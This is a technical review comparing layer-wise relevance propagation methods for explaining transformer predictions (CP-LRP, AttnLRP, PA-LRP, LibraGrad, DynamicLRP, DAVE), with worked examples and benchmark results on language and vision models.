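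Ali and colleagues also looked for gender bias in a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews. They added up the relevance of people's names and found no consistent difference between male and female ones. The names that pushed predictions most strongly towards positive were mostly common Western male names, such as "barry" and "coen", while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that pushed most strongly towards negative. They argue that relevance separates a name's contribution from that of the words around it. But every token vector above the first block includes information from surrounding tokens, and they didn't check the result by swapping names within the same sentence.

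### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that holding the attention weights constant gives zero relevance to the weights and to the queries and keys that produce them. A token can still receive relevance for the content it passes on through its value vector, but not for influencing where the model attends.

Suppose a language model reads "Anna lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo. Ben lives in" and predicts "Oslo". One head might use information from the last "Ben" to find the right city and copy it. CP-LRP assigns the relevance of that copying step to "Oslo" and none to the last "Ben" for its part in the query, although replacing that "Ben" with "Anna" should change the answer. The map shows what the head copied but not why the head attended to it.

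The conservation equation cannot detect this omission, because the total is correct either way. Whether the omission matters depends on the task. In sentiment classification, emotional words tend to decide the answer themselves, so the 2022 text experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) credit the method with a considerable improvement but object that it avoids the non-linear operations instead of dealing with them.

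Freezing is still used, including in methods that trace a prediction to parts of a language model. *HiLRP* made it the default for attention in 2026 because it kept 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for a rule that passes relevance through the softmax. Nishankar and colleagues also found that freezing did not work for MobileViT-v2, which normalises over all positions of the image at once. Subtracting the mean therefore makes every position depend on the whole image, which spreads relevance across it. Holding that mean constant as well made localisation worse without improving conservation, and they left the model out of their conservation results.

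## Sending relevance through the softmax, and whether it helps (2024–2026)

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, which CP-LRP leaves out. Both methods use the epsilon rule for most linear layers, but they handle the softmax and the product of attention weights and values differently. Later tests gave mixed results on whether sending relevance through the softmax improves the scores, partly because they measured different things.

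### An equal split at every product

When a network multiplies two activations, AttnLRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so a Shapley value with a zero baseline credits both equally. A Taylor expansion counts the relevance twice, and removing the excess equally from both factors gives the same rule.

For a whole head with attention weights $A$, values $V$ and output $O$, the rule is

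$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominators. This conserves relevance. It also gives the same numbers as the normalisation that Chefer and colleagues had applied to matrix products in 2020, so AttnLRP's contribution at this step is a derivation. The equal split is also the "half" rule that had done almost no better than random on LSTMs. Its results on transformers suggest that the LSTM finding does not carry over to attention.

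Activation functions such as GELU have one input and one output, so AttnLRP passes all their relevance straight through. It treats the division in LayerNorm the same way, which is equivalent to freezing the scale. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, but that approximates LayerNorm poorly. With the usual 0.000001 added to the variance, the slope at zero is about 1,000, whereas LayerNorm multiplies a token with a standard deviation of 1 by about 1. The rule still works because the constant term that makes up the difference is assigned to the same input.

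### What the softmax passes on

For the softmax, let $q_i$ be the matching scores and $p_i$ the attention weights that it computes from them. The rule is

$$R(q_i)=q_i\Big(R(p_i)-p_i\sum_jR(p_j)\Big)$$

The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual matching scores. Arras and colleagues prove that it is the same as gradient × input for this one operation.

Suppose the matching scores of two tokens are ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first weight has a relevance of 0.6 and the second has none. The first matching score then receives 1.10 × (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.165, and the second receives 0 because its value is 0. The other 0.435 goes no further. The Taylor expansion shows where it goes, because it writes the weight of 0.75 as a sum of parts:

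| Part of the attention weight | Size | Share of the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| First matching score | 0.206 | 0.165 |
| Second matching score | 0 | 0 |
| Weight that the softmax would give if both scores were zero | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Approximation error | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Sum | 0.750 | 0.600 |

The last two parts form a constant that belongs to no input, much like the bias of a linear layer. Achtibat and colleagues therefore count its relevance as preserved, as Bach and his co-authors did with the relevance of biases. Arras and colleagues state that the rule does not conserve relevance between the softmax's output and its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng and colleagues, describes AttnLRP's rules as locally conservative, which is true only if the constant counts as a recipient of relevance. The scores of the input tokens alone do not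 add up to the logit. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out that LRP methods for transformers had also violated conservation by ignoring position encodings.

In 2020, Voita, Sennrich and Titov restored the total by dividing the constant's share between the matching scores. Here, the second matching score would then receive about 0.22, although its value is 0. The next step divides relevance by that value, so the result explodes. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, positive and negative scores reached magnitudes of about 10<sup>15</sup>, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Passing each attention weight's relevance unchanged to its matching score had the same effect.

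The rule also inherits the saturation problem of gradients, so AttnLRP credits queries and keys mainly when a head spreads its attention over several tokens. With matching scores of 6.9 and 0, the first weight is 0.999, and a relevance of 0.6 shrinks to 0.004 as it passes back through the softmax. In the earlier example about Anna and Ben, if a head attends almost entirely to "Oslo", the last "Ben" would therefore still get almost no relevance for its part in the query.

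The two-token head from the section on CP-LRP shows the combined effect. It has tokens 2 and 1, a query of 1 and an output of 1.75. The last column shows how much the output falls when one number is set to zero and everything is recomputed.

| | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (2) | 1.91 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Second token (1) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
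| Query | 0.21 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 2.16 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.20 |

AttnLRP assigns the query some relevance, though far less than its real effect, and assigns 0.77 of the output's relevance to the softmax's constant. The halving also compounds over layers. When information passes through three attention steps as part of value vectors, AttnLRP assigns it an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would along that route. Residual connections don't halve relevance, so AttnLRP favours routes with few attention steps more than CP-LRP does.

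### One backward pass

AttnLRP is again gradient × input with a few changes to the code. The softmax needs no change, because its rule already is gradient × input. For a product of two activations $z_a$ and $z_b$, Arras and colleagues use

$$\hat z=\tfrac12\,z_az_b+\big[\tfrac12\,z_az_b\big]_{\text{detach}}$$

The forward pass gives the same result, but gradients flow back through only the first half, so each factor receives half the relevance. CP-LRP detaches the attention weights, while AttnLRP keeps them attached and halves the gradient.

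Achtibat and colleagues originally released a library, LXT, that replaces the backward function of every layer. The new code was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as that version on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. LXT's documentation now describes its explicit implementation as slow. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the single-pass form to forecasting models and averages absolute relevance over many samples to estimate how strongly a forecast depends on each input.

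AttnLRP needs the same number of model runs however long the text is, whereas perturbation methods need more runs for longer texts. Its main constraint is memory. Applying AttnLRP to a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model with a full context of 4,096 tokens required more memory than four 40-gigabyte processors had, although perturbation methods could run on the same processors.

### Results on language models

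Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 on film reviews and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. They replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's logit. They also had Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL answer questions about a passage, and counted how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer. Higher is better in every column.

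| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TransMM | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

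AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column. The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. On a second measure for Mixtral, the overlap between positively scored tokens and the answer, AttnLRP scored 0.72, below the 0.83 scored by AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time.

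CP-LRP's poor result on Mixtral is not only a result of freezing attention. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral have MLPs that multiply two activations, which the 2022 paper had not discussed. Mixtral also has several alternative MLPs per layer, called experts, and a routing step that weights them with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by freezing one factor of each of these products. They then replaced its rules with their own, one type of layer at a time:

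| Rules | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP also in the MLP products | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| AttnLRP also in expert routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

On LLaMA 2, only about half of the improvement comes from attention. On Mixtral, attention accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points. Flan-T5 has none of the additional products, and its gap was already small. The first step changes both the equal split and the softmax rule, so the table does not show how much the softmax rule alone contributes.

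Other researchers have begun to use the scores to control models. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, did this with language models that also take in images or sound. These models sometimes describe things that are not there, often when the text tokens receive most of the relevance. At each generation step, the method adjusts the model's keys and values so that AttnLRP assigns more relevance to the image or sound. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about whether an object appears in a picture from 79.8% to 87.9%. In picture descriptions, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. The scores evidently contain usable information, but the main results do not include a version with CP-LRP for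 comparison.

### Results on vision transformers

Basic LRP rules gave speckled maps on vision transformers but not on language models. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients in deep networks and suspect that text is less affected because it consists of discrete units. Their remedy is an older variant of LRP, the gamma rule. For a positive output, it is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}+\gamma\,(a_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_h\big(a_hw_{hj}+\gamma\,(a_hw_{hj})^+\big)}\,R_j$$

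and for a negative output it strengthens the negative contributions instead. If an output is the sum of 6 and −1 and has a relevance of 5, the basic rule ($\gamma=0$) returns 6 and −1. With $\gamma=0.25$ the shares are 5.77 and −0.77, and as $\gamma$ grows they approach 5 and 0, the result of the positive-only rule.

A search over settings led them to use $\gamma=0.25$ for the layer that embeds the patches and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention. They tested the methods on 3,200 ImageNet images, again measuring the area between the two perturbation curves:

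| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

The gamma rule improved CP-LRP by 1.9 to 3.5 points. AttnLRP's own rules for attention added another 0.07 to 0.20, and the smallest of these gains is about the size of the measurement error. So most of AttnLRP's lead over the 2022 method on images comes from a rule that LRP used before it was adapted to transformers, and that doesn't involve the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters. They also warn that other models may need different values of $\gamma$.

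### When bracketing changes the scores

Sundararajan et al. objected in 2017 that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. You et al. prove that AttnLRP's equal split has this problem, using the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the first split gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, and the second split gives 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

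| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out depends only on the function, so it is the same for both networks.

You and colleagues then built two small attention networks without a softmax. One multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first, which gives the same result. With shared weights, both recognised 85% of handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set correlated with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07), which measure the effect of removing pixels. Integrated gradients satisfied this axiom by giving both networks identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

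In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so You and colleagues could not run the same test there. One remedy is to treat the whole product as a single operation. AttnLRP's rule gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance, so 2 × 3 × 4 gives 8, 8 and 8. You and colleagues similarly suggest merging larger blocks of operations in attention before propagating relevance, but they have not tested this.

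### Agreement with leave-one-out

The second part of the critique concerns ordinary transformers. You and colleagues trained BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDb). They then masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores. They also ran perturbation tests in both directions. "Gap" is the difference between the results in the two directions.

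| Data set and scores | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower) | Gap (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDb, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDb, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
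| IMDb, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, but barely better on IMDb. Rollout and integrated gradients scored between −0.05 and 0.08 on both datasets.

You and colleagues repeat the usual defence of AttnLRP, that it wins on insertion and deletion tests, but their figures only partly support it. AttnLRP has the larger gap on SST, because of the test that removes the most relevant tokens first, but CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDb. The 2024 tests on LLaMA 2, which has many more parameters than BERT and an MLP with additional products, are better evidence for AttnLRP.

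To find where the difference arises, You and colleagues switched individual layers of BERT from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they switched middle and late layers. On SST, the largest gains from switching a single layer came around layers 6 and 10 of 12. In early layers, AttnLRP's treatment was sometimes better.

They blame the softmax rule for two kinds of error. First, they say LRP spreads relevance evenly when attention is uniform by default, but AttnLRP's rule passes on no relevance when all matching scores are zero. Second, they argue that a first-order expansion describes small changes, while removing a token is a large one. This second objection is sound, and saturated heads are the clearest case. However, CP-LRP also sends the full relevance through the values, while AttnLRP sends half. You and colleagues note that the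 comparison combines both differences, so it is not evidence that the softmax alone is at fault.

### The comparison with ALTI-Logit

Arras and colleagues compared both versions of LRP with ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method for language models that also breaks down the logit but works mostly with whole tokens. The last token's final vector is the sum of what each attention block and each MLP added to it through the residual connections. ALTI-Logit calculates how much each addition contributed to the logit. It then divides each attention block's contribution among the tokens that block attended to, keeping attention weights and normalisation scales frozen as in CP-LRP. It traces those tokens back to the input by multiplying one table per layer, as rollout does. It does not trace the MLPs' contributions back to the input, so the input tokens account for only part of the logit.

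The test used the sentences described earlier in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. These are the percentages of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

| Scores | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
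| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

AttnLRP scores far higher than the other methods on Llama and beats CP-LRP on BERT, but it comes third on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which places LayerNorm after each block and would have required a redesign of the method. An earlier evaluation had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. Marking the correct subject raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a different measure, the mean reciprocal rank of the subject.

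Arras and colleagues cannot explain why the ranking depends on the model family. The extra product in Llama's MLPs may be one cause, given how much the equal split there had helped on LLaMA 2, but BERT has no such product and AttnLRP still beats CP-LRP on it. The start-of-text token may be another. ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both freeze attention, and both have given this token a high score, ALTI-Logit in Arras and colleagues' Llama examples and CP-LRP in a LLaMA 2 example from Achtibat and colleagues. If the start token takes one of the top two places, only one is left for the subject. This should not affect GPT-2, whose tokeniser does not add a start token.

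### Frozen attention in vision transformers in 2026

Some researchers have chosen to freeze attention rather than use AttnLRP's full rules. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied a vision transformer that recognises individual wild gorillas in photographs. They used LXT with CP-LRP inside the attention blocks because it conserved relevance "substantially better" than the full equal split, though they give no figures. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues had made the same choice for the same reason. Gradient × input gives black pixels no relevance, which is a problem for maps of dark animals, so Nolting and colleagues measured each pixel against the average colour of its image. The corrected maps suggested that the model may use a shortcut, because in pictures of females nursing an infant, much of the evidence for "female" was on the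 infant.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes through the network, and its method keeps attention weights fixed. On ViT-B/16, with 565 test images, the version that localised best placed 71.1% of the relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 64.4% for AttnLRP. Letting ordinary gradients through the attention blocks reduced the 71.1% to 62.4%, although the other settings had been chosen for localisation and the paper does not report retuning them. AttnLRP did better on the same model at pixel flipping, which tests how much damage is done by removing the pixels a method marks as relevant. It scored 6.43 against 7.48, where lower is better, and a version of the game method tuned for faithfulness scored 6.78.

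### Why each rule can win

The leave-one-out rows for BERT show that a method can agree with leave-one-out and still do poorly in perturbation tests. Ranking the words of IMDb reviews by leave-one-out itself produced a gap of 3.14, less than half of what either version of LRP achieved. Long reviews repeat their verdict in many words, and leave-one-out misses this redundant evidence because it removes only one word at a time. A perturbation test keeps removing words until the repetition is gone, so methods that credit all of those words score better.

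Correlation also depends on the relative size of the scores, while a perturbation test uses only their order. If removing three words changes the logit by 10, 1 and 0, a method that scores them 1, 0.9 and 0 ranks them perfectly, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.65 with the logit changes. AttnLRP's halving at each attention step and the losses in the softmax change the relative size of scores, so they could lower its correlation even where the ranking is good.

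The two directions of the perturbation test also reward different parts of a ranking. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the score depends heavily on the top few, which AttnLRP chose better on SST. Removing the least relevant first tests how well a method identifies words that do not matter or that oppose the prediction, and CP-LRP did this better. The gap combines the two scores, so a method with a small lead can be better in one direction and worse in the other.

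Conservation is not a basis for choosing between the rules, because AttnLRP deliberately leaves relevance in the softmax's constant term. CP-LRP is better for reading each score as a share of the output, but its scores leave out why a head attends where it does.

For a standard vision transformer, sending relevance through the softmax instead of freezing attention makes little difference in perturbation tests once the gamma rule is used, and freezing attention takes less compute. For language models like LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, the evidence favours AttnLRP, but about half of its advantage comes from how it handles products outside attention. The 2024 ablation always changed attention first, so it never tested the compromise of freezing attention and splitting relevance equally in the other products.

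## Position encodings, unbalanced gradients and attention without softmax (2024–2026)

CP-LRP and AttnLRP trace relevance back to the tokens but give no score to position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In 2025, Bakish and colleagues, including Chefer and Wolf, argued that this discards part of the explanation. Their method, positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), extends AttnLRP with rules for position encodings.

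### Relevance for positions

ViT and BERT add a learned position vector $P_i$ to the embedding $E_i$ of token $i$. PA-LRP divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$ using the basic proportional rule, coordinate by coordinate:

$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{E_i+P_i+\varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

Suppose a coordinate has the value 4, with 3 coming from the patch and 1 from its position. If the coordinate's relevance is 8, the patch gets 6 and the position gets 2. Earlier maps showed only the patch's 6. The same rule applies to the original transformer's sinusoidal encodings, which are fixed instead of learned. In the vision transformer DeiT, positions received 17% of the relevance in the tiny version, 22% in the small one and 9% in the base one.

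Rotary encodings, which LLaMA and many other language models use, work differently. In every layer they rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. PA-LRP treats the rotation as a factor in a product, so AttnLRP's equal split gives it half the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and half that of the rotated key $\tilde k_i$:

$$R(\text{rotation}_i)=\tfrac12R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde k_i)$$

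Each layer stores this relevance separately. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its positions in all layers.

The argument for PA-LRP's rotary rule is weaker than the one for its learned-encoding rule, because older rules lose no relevance at the rotation. They treat the rotation as a constant and pass all the relevance on to the query and key, while PA-LRP assigns some of it to the position. The rotary rule also requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it cannot be combined with CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants.

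Bakish and colleagues support the claim with an example of a single attention layer and two tokens, where the position encoding adds a term for distance to the matching scores. All query, key and value weights are zero, and each value is the same constant. Existing rules give both tokens a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful because the output depends on position. But their calculation leaves out the softmax. With the softmax, the attention weights would sum to 1, and the output would be the same constant regardless of position. Changing either token's content has no effect on the output with or without the softmax, so zero seems a reasonable score.

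It is also debatable whether a position's relevance should be assigned to the patch at that position. The vector $P_i$ is the same for every image, like a bias, and it stays in place when a perturbation test covers the patch.

The main tests used LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. They followed the activation and pruning tests of Ali and colleagues.

| Scores | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning error (lower) |
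|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 6.548 |
| Positions only | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without separate storage per layer | 0.759 | 7.158 |

Positions alone do nearly as well as AttnLRP. Their relevance also reflects the token's content, which makes this less surprising, because a rotation's relevance is half that of the query and key it acts on, and these depend on content. PA-LRP's gain also depends on dropping negative scores layer by layer, and without that step it does worse than AttnLRP on both tests (last row). Dropping these scores means that the final map no longer conserves relevance, although the propagation rules do.

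Other gains were modest. With LLaMA 3, the activation score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On DeiT, PA-LRP improved the score on the test that removes the least relevant pixels first by an average of 4 points for the predicted class, but it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant pixels first.

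### LibraGrad and the balance of gradients

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proposed a single condition to explain why gradient methods work better on convolutional networks than on transformers. They started from FullGrad, an older method that applies gradient × input to every bias $b_k$ as well as to the input. A network meets their condition, FullGrad-completeness, if these scores add up to the output:

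$$f(x)=\sum_ix_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_kb_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

Convolutions, ReLU, average pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation at test time all meet it, because close to a given input each is a linear function plus a constant. Mehri and colleagues prove that a chain of complete functions is also complete, so it is enough to repair a network one operation at a time. In a transformer, four kinds of operation need repair:

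| Operation | Effect on the total | LibraGrad's repair | Earlier use of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Not conserved | Freeze the attention weights | CP-LRP |
| LayerNorm | Falls almost to zero | Freeze the divisor | CP-LRP |
| GELU and similar activations | Not conserved | Freeze the ratio of output to input | Later CP-LRP code |
| Product of two MLP branches | Doubled | Halve both gradients | AttnLRP |

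The paper describes freezing as pruning a backward path and halving as scaling one. It proves that the four repairs, all of which already existed, together make a whole transformer complete. It also proposes using the repaired gradients in any gradient-based method, including Grad-CAM.

The guarantee covers only the sum of the scores. For a product of two branches, the theorem allows any two scaling factors that add up to 1, so 5 and −4 would satisfy it just as ½ and ½ would. In tests on seven model families, the gap between the logit and the sum of the scores was 0.0 for repaired FullGrad and averaged 11.0 for ordinary FullGrad.

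LibraGrad freezes attention and splits the other products equally, a combination that the 2024 ablation of AttnLRP had not tested. On a deletion test with EVA2-S, a model that has such products in its MLPs, gradient × input with LibraGrad's repairs scored 64.1, AttnLRP 63.5 and CP-LRP 48.0. So sending relevance through the softmax did not help AttnLRP on this model. Nobody has reported the same comparison for LLaMA 2 or Mixtral, where AttnLRP's advantage was largest.

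The next table gives averages over the seven families, using 1,000 ImageNet images for the deletion test and 5,000 for the segmentation test. Higher scores are better in both tests. The TransMM averages leave out one family that has no class token.

| Method | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, repaired | Segmentation, ordinary | Segmentation, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
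| A variant of Grad-CAM | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| TransMM | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

AttnLRP averaged 44.9 and 50.4, about the same as repaired gradient × input on deletion and somewhat worse on segmentation. FullGrad+, the best method in the table, scores much higher than either because it also sums gradient × activation from the input of every layer. This counts the same evidence many times, so its attributions do not add up to the logit and the guarantee does not apply to it.

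The repairs improve gradient methods on average but not in every case, although Mehri and colleagues say they do so "universally". The Grad-CAM variant's segmentation score on DeiT3 fell from 60.3 to 46.7, and gradient × input got worse on a set of bone X-rays.

An ablation on EVA2-S suggests that LayerNorm is the main problem, as the 2022 experiments with CP-LRP did. Repaired FullGrad+ scored 71.7 on deletion. Leaving out the attention repair lowered this to 65.2, and leaving out the LayerNorm repair lowered it to 49.9. Leaving out both gave 61.2, so freezing attention without repairing LayerNorm was worse than doing neither. The repair for activation functions changed the score by only 0.1.

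The eighth family was MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention. It mixes information between patches using learned weights that are the same for every image. Mehri and colleagues report that their repairs help with this model too, and conclude that the core issue is unbalanced gradients rather than attention. This agrees with the ablation, because MLP-Mixer still has LayerNorm and GELU.

### Rules for elementary operations

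LibraGrad still requires a programmer to find each attention head and normalisation layer and replace its code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) tried to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. PyTorch already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP goes backwards through the same graph and applies one of 47 rules at each step.

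The graph does not store everything LRP needs. The derivative of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch stores neither, but a relevance rule depends on their sizes. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues backwards until it reaches an operation that did store a value. From there it recomputes the missing terms and sends the postponed relevance down the path it has just searched. At residual connections, two branches can wait for each other, and the program then searches ahead of the normal order. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time still grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

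Lee and Millan Arias base their claim that DynamicLRP is independent of architecture on the share of operations it covers. Across 15 models for images, text and sound, it had a rule for 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were in the state-space model Mamba, all of the same type. Even a few missing rules can matter if relevance has to pass through those operations in every block, though they expect the gap to be easy to close.

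Having a rule for an operation does not make it the right rule. They tested faithfulness on four of the 15 models, none of them a state-space model:

| Model | Test | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | Area between perturbation curves | 1.77 | 1.69 (Zennit, an LRP library) |
| ViT-B/16 | Area between perturbation curves | 1.46 | 1.46 (AttnLRP) |
| RoBERTa-large | Top token lies in the correct answer | 93.7% | – |
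| Flan-T5-large | Top token lies in the correct answer | 95.1% | – |

The settings chosen for ViT-B/16 imitate AttnLRP, with the gamma rule in linear layers and no relevance propagated through the softmax. AttnLRP's attention rules were switched on for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa. A user therefore still has to choose settings for each architecture, even if no new code is necessary.

Elementary operations also do not indicate their purpose. Multiplication combines two branches in LLaMA's MLPs, where splitting relevance equally works well. It also applies the scale in RMSNorm, a simpler form of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean, and there the other methods freeze the scale. If a program computes RMSNorm from elementary steps, splitting every product equally would send half the relevance into the scale. DynamicLRP's addition rule splits relevance according to the absolute size of each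 term, so it hides negative contributions, as Otsuki and colleagues' rule does. The evidence supports the claim that DynamicLRP runs on almost any architecture, but not that its scores are faithful on all of them.

### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe every layer of a vision transformer in the same form, as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a bias:

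$$F(X)=L(X)\,X+B$$

The derivative of this layer is the sum of $L(X)$ and a term that comes from the change in $L$ when the input changes. For example, a layer that computes $x^2$ can be written with $L(x)=x$. At $x=3$ the derivative is 6, of which 3 comes from $L$ and 3 from the change in $L$. DAVE keeps only $L$, and multiplying it by the input gives 9, the layer's output.

In a transformer, this first step is the same as CP-LRP with a rule for activation functions, derived in a different way. Its new element is an average over slightly altered copies of the image:

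$$\tilde W(X)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X+\epsilon))\big)\Big]$$

$W$ is the product of all the layers' matrices, $\tau$ is a rotation of up to 20 degrees, $\tau^{-1}$ rotates the resulting map back, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The final map is $\tilde W(X)$ multiplied by the input. Pixel maps of vision transformers often show a grid along the edges of the patches. The grid does not move when the image rotates, so it blurs once the maps are rotated back, while the parts that follow the object reinforce each other.

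Wróbel and colleagues measured how often the highest point of the map fell on the object, in percent:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 |
| Transformer Attribution | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

DAVE placed the largest share of its map inside the object's box on three of the four models, mostly by small margins. It also improved the maps of B-cos networks, which are designed to explain their own decisions. DAVE kept the class's probability highest in a faithfulness test that removed the least relevant pixels first. The paper does not report results for removing the most relevant pixels first.

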